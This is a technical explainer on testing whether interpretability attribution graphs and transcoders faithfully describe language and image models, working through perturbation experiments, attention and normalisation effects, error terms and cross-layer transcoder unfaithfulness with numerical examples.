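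The closest relative of the perturbation cosine is a measurement in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which compares how an MLP and its transcoder would respond to very small changes. It uses the Jacobian, a matrix $J$ whose entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. If $\hat{J}$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, the similarity of the two is

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}\hat{J}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} \hat{J}_{ij}^2}}.$$

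This is the ordinary cosine similarity with each matrix treated as one long vector. It is also a kind of average cosine between the changes that very small random perturbations cause in the MLP's output and the transcoder's. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the MLP's output by $J\delta$ and the transcoder's by $\hat{J}\delta$. Averaged over random directions of $\delta$, the dot product of these two changes is proportional to the numerator, and their squared lengths are proportional to the sums in the denominator.

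For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. This looks much worse than the 0.8 that Ameisen and colleagues found, but the Jacobian measure covers only the MLP's response and leaves out the injected vector that the residual stream carries forward. In the earlier example, the real MLP responded to an injected vector of length 1 with a change of length 0.5 at right angles to it. Suppose a transcoder's response is also at right angles to the injected vector and has the same length, but has a cosine of only 0.3 with the real response. The cosine between the full net perturbations is then

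$$\frac{1 + 0.25 \times 0.3}{1.25} = 0.86.$$

So a similarity of 0.3 in the MLP's response is compatible with a cosine above 0.8 in the residual stream. The empty transcoder in that example did slightly better, at 0.89, because a response of the right size but mostly in the wrong direction is worse than no response. The two studies used different models, transcoders and perturbations, so the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues may not have the same problem, but the calculation is a reason to test the MLP's response separately.

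*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also examined which features produced the similarity of 0.3. Some transcoder features are close copies of a single MLP neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. These features alone matched the similarity of the full transcoder. All the other features, which are the main reason for training a transcoder, together reached only about 0.05.

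The paper cautions that it tested only very small changes, not interventions. Ablating a strongly active feature is a much larger change, and the MLP's response to it can differ considerably from what the MLP's Jacobian implies. A transcoder could match the average response over this larger change better or worse than it matches the slope at the starting point.

The paper mainly studies per-layer transcoders, but it also reports preliminary results on cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a cross-layer feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. The paper suggests that cross-layer connections may therefore not be faithful to the underlying model. This goes further than the evidence, because even an accurate feature would not resemble a single neuron if it combined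 the work of several layers. Ameisen and colleagues found similar cosine similarities for the two types of transcoder, which is further evidence against a large difference in faithfulness, at least in their 18-layer model.

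## Testing one proposed mechanism by perturbing groups of features

People usually read an attribution graph to explain one answer, using perhaps ten of its nodes. A score averaged over every feature is weak evidence of whether that explanation is right. To test a particular explanation, Ameisen and colleagues suppress one group of features at a time and check whether the other groups and the output change in the direction the graph implies.

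### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often contains hundreds of nodes, many with nearly the same role. In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one unit, called a supernode.

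They group features by hand, looking for ones that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to test. Ideally, the features in a group promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

The strength of the connection from a source group $N_s$ to a target group $N_t$ is a weighted average over the target features:

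$$\frac{\sum_{t \in N_t} f_t \sum_{s \in N_s} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in N_t} f_t}.$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the normalised weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$, and $f_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose the target group has two features. The first gets 80% of its input from outside the group, including 60% from the source group. The second gets 20% from outside, including 10% from the source group. The weights, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to 1, so the connection has a strength of $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. A plain average would give 0.35. The weighted average is higher because it gives less weight to the second feature, which mostly passes on what it receives from its own group.

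Researchers group features by hand after seeing the graph, so the groups depend partly on their judgement. Some features in a group also have other meanings. The "Michael Jordan" group in one case study, for example, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player's name.

In a typical test, researchers use constrained patching to multiply the activation of every feature in one group by −1. They then record the total activation of every other group as a fraction of its original value. Activations should fall in groups downstream of the suppressed one and stay about the same in groups on other paths. Checking the groups on other paths is important because a large enough disturbance could lower activations throughout the model, however its parts are connected.

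### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Addition is convenient because researchers can label features by checking them on every problem in a fixed set. Ameisen and colleagues plotted where each feature was active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they had only examples of ordinary text, they made many mistakes. For instance, they labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5 when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

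According to the graph, the model works out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately:

- **Ones-digit pathway.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 ("_6" and "_9") activate a group called "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums ending in 5 ("sum = _5").
- **Magnitude pathway.** Features for numbers near 30 and near 59 ("~30" and "~59") activate other features that respond to pairs of approximate numbers. These contribute to features for a sum of about 92 ("sum ~92"). A further path carries information of intermediate precision.

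The results combine in features for sums ending in 95 ("sum = _95"). Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so an approximate size and an exact last digit are enough to give the right answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call features such as "_6 + _9" lookup table features, and they give a mathematical reason to expect them. A feature that reads two numbers directly has a preactivation $h$ that is a sum of one contribution from each number, plus a constant. It follows that

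$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, at least one term on the right must also exceed the threshold, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or a sum of 6. A feature that is active only when the sum is 5 therefore can't be computed directly from the numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

The table gives the effects of suppressing features at the start of each pathway.

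| Suppressed | Fell | Stayed mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| "_6" or "_9" | "_6 + _9", "sum = _5", "sum = _95" | Magnitude pathway, including "sum ~92" |
| "~30" or "~59" | Low-precision lookup features, the magnitude sum and the sum features that depend on it | Ones-digit pathway |

Each row makes the other more convincing. If the researchers had suppressed only the ones-digit features, the magnitude pathway's survival could have meant that it withstands any disturbance of this size. But suppressing "~30" or "~59" disrupted the magnitude pathway, while the ones-digit pathway survived.

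Some of this agreement was nearly certain, because "_6" has a direct edge to "_6 + _9". The drops in "sum = _5" and "sum = _95" are more informative, provided the patched range ended early enough for Haiku's own MLPs to respond to the change in "_6 + _9".

The answers changed too. With "_6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. If so, suppressing "_9" should make it answer 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about "such numerology".

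A small calculation supports their caution. If suppressing either feature produced one of the nine wrong last digits at random, the doubling rule would still be right at least once in two attempts with probability $1 - (8/9)^2$, or about 21%. The graph implies that the ones digit should change while the approximate size stays the same, and both answers fit that. It doesn't imply doubling, since reversing the sign of "_6" does not turn it into a second "_9".

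Suppressing later groups gave less definite answers. With "_6 + _9" suppressed, the model's predictions spread over a range of 5, which makes sense if it still had the approximate size of the sum but had lost the exact last digit. With "sum = _95" suppressed, the predictions spread over a wider range, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest may come from the "sum ~92" features.

Earlier work on neurons, rather than transcoder features, also gives this account some support. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models add using parallel rules of thumb, some about magnitude and some about remainders such as the last digit. This makes it less likely that the separate pathways are an artefact of how the transcoder divides up the computation.

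### Parallel paths in a factual recall prompt

The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% probability. In the graph, the words "plays" and "sport" lead to features that promote sports in general. "Michael Jordan" leads to features about basketball, which promote "basketball" and inhibit "football".

Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group of features had a large effect on the output and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the paths run in parallel. If the name instead activated the sport features and these produced the answer, suppressing the "Michael Jordan" group should have greatly weakened the "sport" group. Suppressing the "basketball discussion" group, which lies between the name and the answer, also had a large effect on the output.

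Only half of this comparison provides much evidence. Attention in these models reaches back to earlier words but not forward, and "plays" and "sport" come after "Jordan", so suppressing features on those words cannot affect features on the name under any mechanism. When the researchers suppressed "Michael Jordan", the "sport" group changed little. This result is informative because information could have passed in that direction.

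That result matters because cross-layer transcoders can rewrite a serial circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this in a toy model like the XOR network described earlier.

### Groups, directions and layer ranges

Ameisen and colleagues describe the validation in their case studies as very coarse. They usually perturbed several features at once, checked only the direction of the effects, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also call their choice of steering strengths "somewhat ad-hoc".

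Perturbing a whole group of features tests only their combined effect. If five of the six features in a group promote the next group and one inhibits it, the total effect will probably still have the expected direction, and the experiment won't reveal that one edge is wrong. Perturbing groups is still reasonable when the explanation is about groups. For example, an explanation of how a model computes 36 + 59 doesn't have to specify which of several "sum = _5" features contributed most.

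A more serious weakness is that the test checks only the direction of each change. When researchers suppress features with mostly positive edges, they expect nearly everything downstream to fall, but general damage to the model could produce the same pattern. Checking that the groups predicted not to change stay the same helps rule out general damage, but it does not reveal when a prediction has the right sign and the wrong size.

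The best range of layers differs between groups, so in the acronym study Ameisen and colleagues chose each group's end layer to be the one at which suppression lowered the correct token's logit most.

The best of many results looks stronger than a typical one. Suppose there were no real connection, but each of ten ranges still had a 5% chance of producing a convincing fall. If the ranges were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one produced such a fall. Real ranges overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

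The selection mainly inflates the effect on the output, which the researchers maximised. They did not select for changes in the intermediate groups, so those changes are better evidence. A researcher could also avoid most of the problem by using the graph to choose the layer range in advance. For example, "Analytics" acts mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so an experiment on it could end its range at layer 12 without any search.

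### Steering strength and the acronym prompt

In the acronym study, suppressing the features for a word lowered the activation of the group that promotes that word's first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered the activation of the group that promotes "DA", as the graph implies. But suppressing "say _A", the group that promotes an A in the second position, had only a minor effect on the output at a strength of −1, though it had a clear effect at −5.

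Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons. The "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and "say _A" influences the output only indirectly, through the "DA" group. The difference in group size makes −5 less extreme than it sounds. Multiplying an activation $a$ by −1 changes it by $-2a$, and multiplying it by −5 changes it by $-6a$. If all seven features had an activation of 1, suppressing "say D_" at −1 would reduce total activation by 12, and suppressing "say _A" at −5 would reduce it by only 6.

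Even so, choosing the steering strength by trial makes it hard for a graph to fail the test. If researchers respond to a weak result at −1 by trying −5, and then −10 if that is also weak, they may never have to conclude that the connection is missing. Very strong steering can also change the output by pushing the model into a state that normal text never produces.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that plain ablation is often too weak because it captures only part of a mechanism. Many features may share a role, and the ablated group can leave some of them out. Some relevant information may also be in the reconstruction error, which steering does not change. Constrained patching also leaves in place a feature's contributions to layers beyond the patched range.

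A simple calculation gives a sense of the strength required. Suppose a group carries a share $p$ of some signal, and the remaining $1-p$ is out of the researchers' reach. Multiplying the group by $m$ leaves a total signal of $pm + (1-p)$, which is zero when

$$m = 1 - \frac{1}{p}.$$

A group that carries half the signal needs a factor of −1 to cancel the whole signal, and a group that carries a sixth needs −5. On this account, reversing a feature can come closer to removing the concept than ablating the feature does. A group with no effect until −5 may also be only a small part of the mechanism, so experimenters should report the results at weaker factors along with the result at −5.

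### Blind labelling in an image generator

*DifFRACT* dealt with some of these problems in its experiments on FLUX.1[schnell]. The researchers usually steered groups of two to six features and judged the effect on the final image, which also depends on later parts of the model that the graphs do not describe.

The researchers ran ten of the experiments blind. Annotators saw the prompt, the original image and an image generated from the same random seed with the intervention. They answered one fixed question, such as whether the cat was still there, by choosing from a preset list of labels. They did not know which intervention had produced the image, and the researchers shuffled the order. There were 4,099 image pairs in total.

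Three annotators labelled every pair in five of the experiments, and a single annotator labelled the other five. Agreement between the three, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71–0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 90% of items when chance would give 60% have a kappa of 0.75.

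In the graphs, the prompt's influence fell from about 90% of the total at the first of the model's four steps to about 5% at the last. One experiment tested this pattern by suppressing the text features for "cat" at different steps. Suppressing them during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images. Suppressing them at the same strength during the last two steps removed it from none of 36 images. Since only the timing differed, the strength of the suppression cannot explain the result.

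Another experiment compared two groups of five features on prompts for a baseball bat. The first group was active on the words "baseball bat". The researchers used the graph to find the second group, which was active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the second group left a bat-shaped object that annotators no longer recognised as a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, compared with 27.1% for the first group.

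The size of that effect depends heavily on who or what labels the images. When the researchers used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, for the same task, it found the outcome in only 37.5% of images because it still classified many of the stick-like objects as bats. The difference between the two groups was still in the same direction.

*DifFRACT* also shows that the useful range of strengths can be narrow, so a test at a single strength may miss an effect. To move a red object to the right, the researchers amplified a feature for "right" and suppressed one for "left" by the same factor. At a strength of 3, the layout stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10, the red object was on the right in 85% of images, but 59 of 80 images were degraded beyond recognition at 30.

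Blind labelling can't prevent bias in the choice of experiments. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs before choosing their case studies. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked, and they reported failures. In one failure, amplifying text features for emptiness on prompts such as "a room without a cat" kept the cat out of 12.5% of images, barely more than the 8.75% without intervention.

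### Comparison with features chosen by co-activation

An intervention can succeed because the chosen features matter, even if the graph is wrong about how they are connected. A useful check is to compare the chosen features with ones that researchers could have chosen without a graph. *DifFRACT* made this comparison for prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which the image generator tends to draw the usual red sign. In the graph, features on the words "stop sign" excite an image feature for red, and features for the requested colour inhibit it.

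The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three text features, which they chose in four different ways. The first method used the graph. The second took the features most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. The third took the features most active on the prompt, and the fourth took those that most distinguished the prompt from a neutral one. The researchers tested eight prompts with 30 images each, and one annotator labelled the images blind.

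| Choice of the three text features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph did better than co-activation at producing the requested colour, but the difference was not statistically significant. A researcher without a graph could have got nearly the same result, so most of the success is weak evidence that the edges are right. The comparison may also favour the graph slightly, because its three features had already worked on three of the eight prompts, in 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each.

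The graph did destroy fewer objects than the other method. It destroyed the object in 33 of 240 images, and 30 of those came from the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate". The researchers suggest that a strawberry needs its colour to be recognisable. But when the vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap in destroyed objects between the two methods shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was not significant.

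Tests on two other image generators favoured the graph more clearly. Among images that showed the unwanted colour without an intervention, intervening on the graph's features corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1[dev], compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and 65.7% in SD3.5-medium, compared with 41.4%. It also destroyed fewer objects in both models. Only the vision-language model labelled these images. It does not seem biased towards the graph, because its labels for the original generator showed a smaller difference in destroyed objects than the human annotator's did.

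Comparable baselines would be useful for the language model case studies. If suppressing equally active features outside the ones-digit pathway also changed 95 to another number in the nineties, the answers 98 and 91 would be much weaker evidence for that pathway.

### Why case studies succeed when long-range predictions fail

Predictions were less successful in the broader perturbation test, where they became poor many layers downstream. Ameisen and colleagues suspect a combination of factors, and several differences between the two kinds of test could contribute.

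The case studies cover mechanisms that the researchers considered interesting, on prompts where attention patterns are not the main part of the computation. The broader test also included less realistic perturbations, such as random directions. Results can therefore be good on the selected mechanisms but worse on average in the broader test.

Measuring the total activation of a group also hides errors in individual features. Suppose each of the six features in a group should fall by 1, but the actual changes vary around that value with a standard deviation of 2. If the variation is normally distributed, a single feature falls only 69% of the time. If the features also vary independently, their total falls 89% of the time. Errors that affect all six features in the same way would not cancel.

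Direction is also easier to predict than size. When the cosine between the predicted and observed changes is 0.5, half the length of the observed change still lies along the predicted direction. A group that responds mainly to that direction will move the right way even though the full prediction is poor. *DifFRACT* found a similar pattern in images of five objects. Amplifying the features for larger numbers produced more objects, but the average counts didn't match those numbers. The average was 5.3 objects without an intervention, 4.3 after amplifying "three", 6.4 after "five" and 8.1 after "seven".

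Errors may also build up over fewer layers in the case studies. If researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to layer 12 of an 18-layer model, only the last few MLPs can respond in ways the graph doesn't predict.

Strong steering works against all of these explanations, because it moves the model further from the point where the local replacement model matches it exactly. Researchers could find out fairly easily how much the grouping contributes by repeating the addition experiments, reporting the change in each "sum = _5" feature separately, and comparing it with the size of the change the graph predicts.

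## Why predicted and observed effects diverge

Researchers make an attribution graph linear by freezing or leaving out parts of the underlying model, and either simplification can make the graph's predictions wrong. The transcoder can also cause errors if it computes its outputs differently from the MLPs it approximates.

The causes of divergence depend on the test. Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns in both models when they compared the models' responses, so changes in attention can't explain the mismatch they found. But such changes may well explain some of the errors in *DifFRACT*'s ablations, where attention patterns could change.

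### Features that switch on after a perturbation

An attribution graph shows only the features active on the original prompt, but a perturbation can activate others. Some of these may take over the role of the suppressed feature, an effect known as self-repair.

Suppose feature T has an activation of 6, of which 4 comes from feature S. A backup feature, R, receives 5 from the prompt and −4 from S, so its preactivation is 1. R's threshold is 2, so it is off. Ablating S raises R's preactivation to 5 and switches R on. If R then adds 3 to T, T ends up at 5, whereas the graph predicts 2.

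Claude 3.5 Haiku has this kind of inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are missing from the graph because they are inactive, so the graph can't predict what happens if an experiment removes the suppression. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active for either name.

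Attention heads can also compensate for one another. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of Haiku's heads to change one of its answers, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts attending to it, but they left a detailed study of this for later.

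If changes in attention can compensate for a perturbation, freezing attention makes a perturbation test easier for a graph to pass. The test that gave a rank correlation of 0.72 froze attention and also fixed the MLP outputs in three layers. It found few pairs with high influence and no effect, but this is evidence only that later MLPs rarely compensate in full.

Researchers can check for self-repair by looking for features that an ablation turns on, then repeating the ablation with those features held at zero. In the example, T would fall to 2, as predicted.

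It is harder to find the backups in advance. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are only "one ablation away" from being active. If $h_R$ is the preactivation of an inactive feature and $\theta_R$ its threshold, ablating S switches it on directly when

$$h_R - A_{S \to R} > \theta_R.$$

For R, this is $1 - (-4) = 5$, which is above 2. The check is easy for one pair, but Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features. Nearly all of them are inactive on any given prompt, and any active feature could be the one suppressing a backup.

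### Attention patterns that would have changed

In the "Aunt Sally" text from earlier, the model repeats "Sally" after the second "Aunt" because of where it attends. An attention head gives each available position $k$ a score $s_k$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose an attention head gives "Sally" a score of 3 and the only other word a score of 1, so "Sally" has an attention weight of 0.88. If the features that mark "Sally" as an aunt's name supply all 3 points, removing them cuts the weight to 0.27. If the head would add 5 to a "say Sally" feature at a weight of 1, its contribution falls from 4.4 to 1.3. The attribution graph has no edge for this effect, so it predicts no change.

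Kamath and colleagues developed a way to trace the scores back to features. A head's score is the product

$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query), $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it attends to (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. Writing each residual stream vector as a sum of feature directions turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

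$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of feature $i$ at the query and feature $j$ at the key, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions. Kamath and colleagues call the terms of this sum QK attributions.

The original graph for "Aunt Sally" left out two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt", mainly because features for first names pair with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

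To test this, they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only when calculating the chosen heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Because the intervention acted only through attention scores, the result is good evidence of an effect that a standard attribution graph can't represent.

Attention can also account for the difference between two opposite answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the prompt says red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back to rather generic features on "banana", which did not explain why the answers differed. The difference was in which heads carried the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fitted and another when it did not. On the "yellow" prompt, weakening one "yellow" feature and strengthening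 one "red" feature in the query inputs to these heads changed the answer to "No".

The simplest check for missing attention effects is to run the same perturbation twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to change. Any difference between the results comes from changes in attention. A graph may also be missing attention effects if it explains the answer mainly by an edge from an earlier copy of it, such as "Sally" to "Sally".

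Adding attention complicates the graphs, because an edge between transcoder features several layers apart can pass through any head, or none, at each layer. With 12 heads per layer and five layers, there are $13^5$, or about 371,000, possible routes before counting token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But these edges also cross the real MLP, which is nonlinear, so the graphs lose the linearity that transcoders provide.

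An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, describes an attempt to replace attention layers with multi-token transcoders. Each transcoder feature has its own weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. This approach led to larger reconstruction errors across layers.

QK attributions explain attention scores, but predicting attention weights takes a further step. If a perturbation raises another word's score, "Sally" loses weight even though its own score is unchanged. Researchers could recompute the weights from all the new scores, but the prediction would no longer be a sum of edges. Other researchers are looking for simpler descriptions of the scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), for example, splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. The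 library that Draye and colleagues released in 2026 still freezes attention when it computes graphs, and they list attention as an important next step.

### Frozen normalisation

A perturbation that makes the residual stream larger also raises the normalisation denominator, which weakens everything else in the stream. Predictions that hold the denominator fixed omit this effect.

In a two-dimensional example, normalising a residual stream of (3, 4) divides it by its length, 5, and gives (0.6, 0.8). A perturbation then adds 5 to the first dimension.

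| | Residual stream | Divided by | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the perturbation | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.60, 0.80) | |
| After, denominator frozen | (8, 4) | 5 | (1.60, 0.80) | (1.00, 0) |
| After, denominator free | (8, 4) | 8.94 | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.29, −0.35) |

The predicted change is more than twice as long as the real one. A feature that reads the second dimension also loses 44% of its input, although the perturbation didn't touch that dimension and the graph predicts no effect.

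For a small perturbation $\delta$ of a residual stream $x$, the frozen calculation gives a change of $\delta/\|x\|$. The true change is

$$\frac{\delta - (\hat{x}\cdot\delta)\,\hat{x}}{\|x\|},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is $x$ divided by its length. The true change lacks the part of $\delta$ that lies along $x$, so it can't be longer than the frozen prediction. Freezing the denominator therefore tends to make predicted effects too large. (Perturbations that greatly shrink the residual stream are an exception.)

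This fits the finding by Ameisen and colleagues that errors in size grow much faster over the layers than errors in direction. A perturbation at right angles to the residual stream raises the normalization denominator by only 0.5% if it is a tenth of the stream's length, but by 41% if it is equally long. In the underlying model, this increase partly limits the perturbation's growth, whereas the local replacement model keeps the denominator fixed.

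Ameisen and colleagues only suspect that normalisation is responsible, and one of their results suggests it is not the whole explanation. Errors in magnitude were worse for larger transcoders, even though the normalisation denominators were frozen in the same way for all of them. The features must also contribute, perhaps by producing overly large changes that an unfrozen denominator would have reduced.

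Freezing the normalisation denominators in the underlying model too, as Ameisen and colleagues did with attention, would test this directly. If the predicted and observed effect sizes then agreed much better, normalisation would be the cause. In a single experiment, normalisation typically changes many unrelated features by about the same factor.

Researchers could instead let the denominators vary in the local replacement model. The replacement model would still match the underlying model on the original prompt, but its interactions would no longer be linear. Computing the edges with the true derivative of the normalisation step would restore linearity, but the contributions would then add up to zero instead of to the target's preactivation, because scaling the whole residual stream doesn't change its normalised value. Freezing the denominators makes the contributions add up correctly but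 misrepresents how the target responds to changes.

### Constant error terms

The stored error term, which is the part of an MLP output that the transcoder missed, stays fixed after a perturbation. In the underlying model, that part depends on the input, so it will usually change.

Suppose an MLP's output is 10, with features accounting for 7 and the error term for 3. A perturbation halves the real output to 5. In the prediction, the features' share falls to 3.5 but the error term stays at 3, giving an output of 6.5. The predicted fall is therefore 3.5, or 70% of the real fall of 5. If an effect had to pass through five such MLPs in a row, the predicted change at the end would be only $0.7^5$, or 17%, of the real change.

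Constant error terms make predicted effects too small when the missing part of the output responds like the rest. They are therefore unlikely to cause the very large errors in size, which arise only when predictions are too large.

More generally, let $y$ be the MLP output, $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's prediction and $e = y - \hat{y}$ the error, and use primes for their values after a perturbation. If the MLP and the transcoder receive the same input,

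$$(y' - y) - (\hat{y}' - \hat{y}) = e' - e.$$

The predicted change is wrong by exactly the change in the error. Researchers can measure this by running the transcoder on the underlying model's perturbed activations and comparing the new error with the stored one. Doing this at each layer would show where a prediction fails, without mixing in mistakes from earlier layers.

The missing part is often large. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and left about 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. Because variance is squared, the typical error was about half the size of the typical variation in the outputs ($\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$). With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15–19. Their method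 moves active features from the last layers to the middle ones, but this lowered the unexplained share in layers 15–19 by only 1.3–1.6 percentage points. Predictions that depend on features in the middle layers are therefore the most exposed to this error.

On unusual prompts, error terms can hide nearly all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request disguised with scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to find out how Haiku had identified the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

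A transcoder's error can change after a perturbation, so it can be large even if it was small or zero on the original prompt.

### Perturbations outside the training data

One reason for the error to change is that a perturbation takes the transcoder beyond the activations it learned from. Suppose part of an MLP computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 3),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For positive $x$, the output rises with $x$ until it reaches 3 and then stays there. If $x$ is always between 0 and 2 in the training text, a transcoder can reproduce the output perfectly with one feature that returns $x$. When researchers push $x$ from 1 to 6, the transcoder's output rises by 5 and the real output rises by 2.

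Strong steering makes predicted and observed effects more likely to diverge, but they can also diverge many layers after a mild perturbation, once errors have accumulated and later features receive combinations of activations that no text produces.

Some training sets also exclude extreme activations that occur naturally. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens whose activations were more than 20 times the average size at any layer, in both training and evaluation. Nearly all of these were the first token of a sequence. Outliers of that size could easily dominate training, but because the evaluation also left them out, the reported error doesn't apply to experiments at the first token.

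Repeating an experiment at several perturbation strengths helps identify the cause of a mismatch. If prediction and observation agree for weak perturbations but diverge for strong ones, the transcoder may be outside its range, although a crossed threshold or a frozen denominator can produce the same pattern. If they disagree even for very weak perturbations, the transcoder responds wrongly even near the original prompt.

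Using more natural intervention values also helps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mainly removed a neuron's influence by setting it to its average over a dataset, because setting it to zero can produce unrealistic activations. This is less of a concern for transcoder features, which are usually zero anyway.

### A different mechanism with the same outputs

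The hardest failure to fix occurs when a transcoder computes the right outputs differently from the model. A cross-layer transcoder may have done this when it merged Copenhagen features into layer 1. In the per-layer graph, those features also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this chain.

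If the underlying model uses such a chain, suppressing a Denmark feature partway along it should weaken the Copenhagen features that follow. The cross-layer graph predicts no such effect, because it attributes the later Copenhagen signal to layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues call this unfaithful only to the extent that the underlying model contains the chain, since the per-layer graph also comes from a stand-in for that model.

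Merging layers is also one reason to use a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that the residual stream of their 18-layer model grows exponentially from layer to layer, as it does in several other models. New information can weaken old information by raising the normalisation denominators, so the model has to keep amplifying anything that later layers use. A cross-layer transcoder can represent all of that amplification with one feature, which makes the graph much easier to read.

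Training rewards merging whether or not the later layers do anything new. The LessWrong post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* traces this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length $w$ to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $w\sqrt{N}$. If $N$ separate features with the same activation each write to one layer instead, their lengths add up to $wN$. For nine layers, the merged feature's length is $3w$, compared with a total of $9w$ for the separate features. Methods that limit the number of active features favour merging even more, because they count one feature instead of nine.

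The post reports signs of this in real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but from all layers about equally in per-layer graphs.

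Zhuo and colleagues' transcoders show a weaker version of this pattern. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token, more than its low error seems to require, and the last layer had only 0.9. But most of layers 10–22 had 12–14, so the transcoders hadn't moved most of the computation to the start. These counts don't prove that a transcoder is unfaithful, since early features may legitimately persist through many layers.

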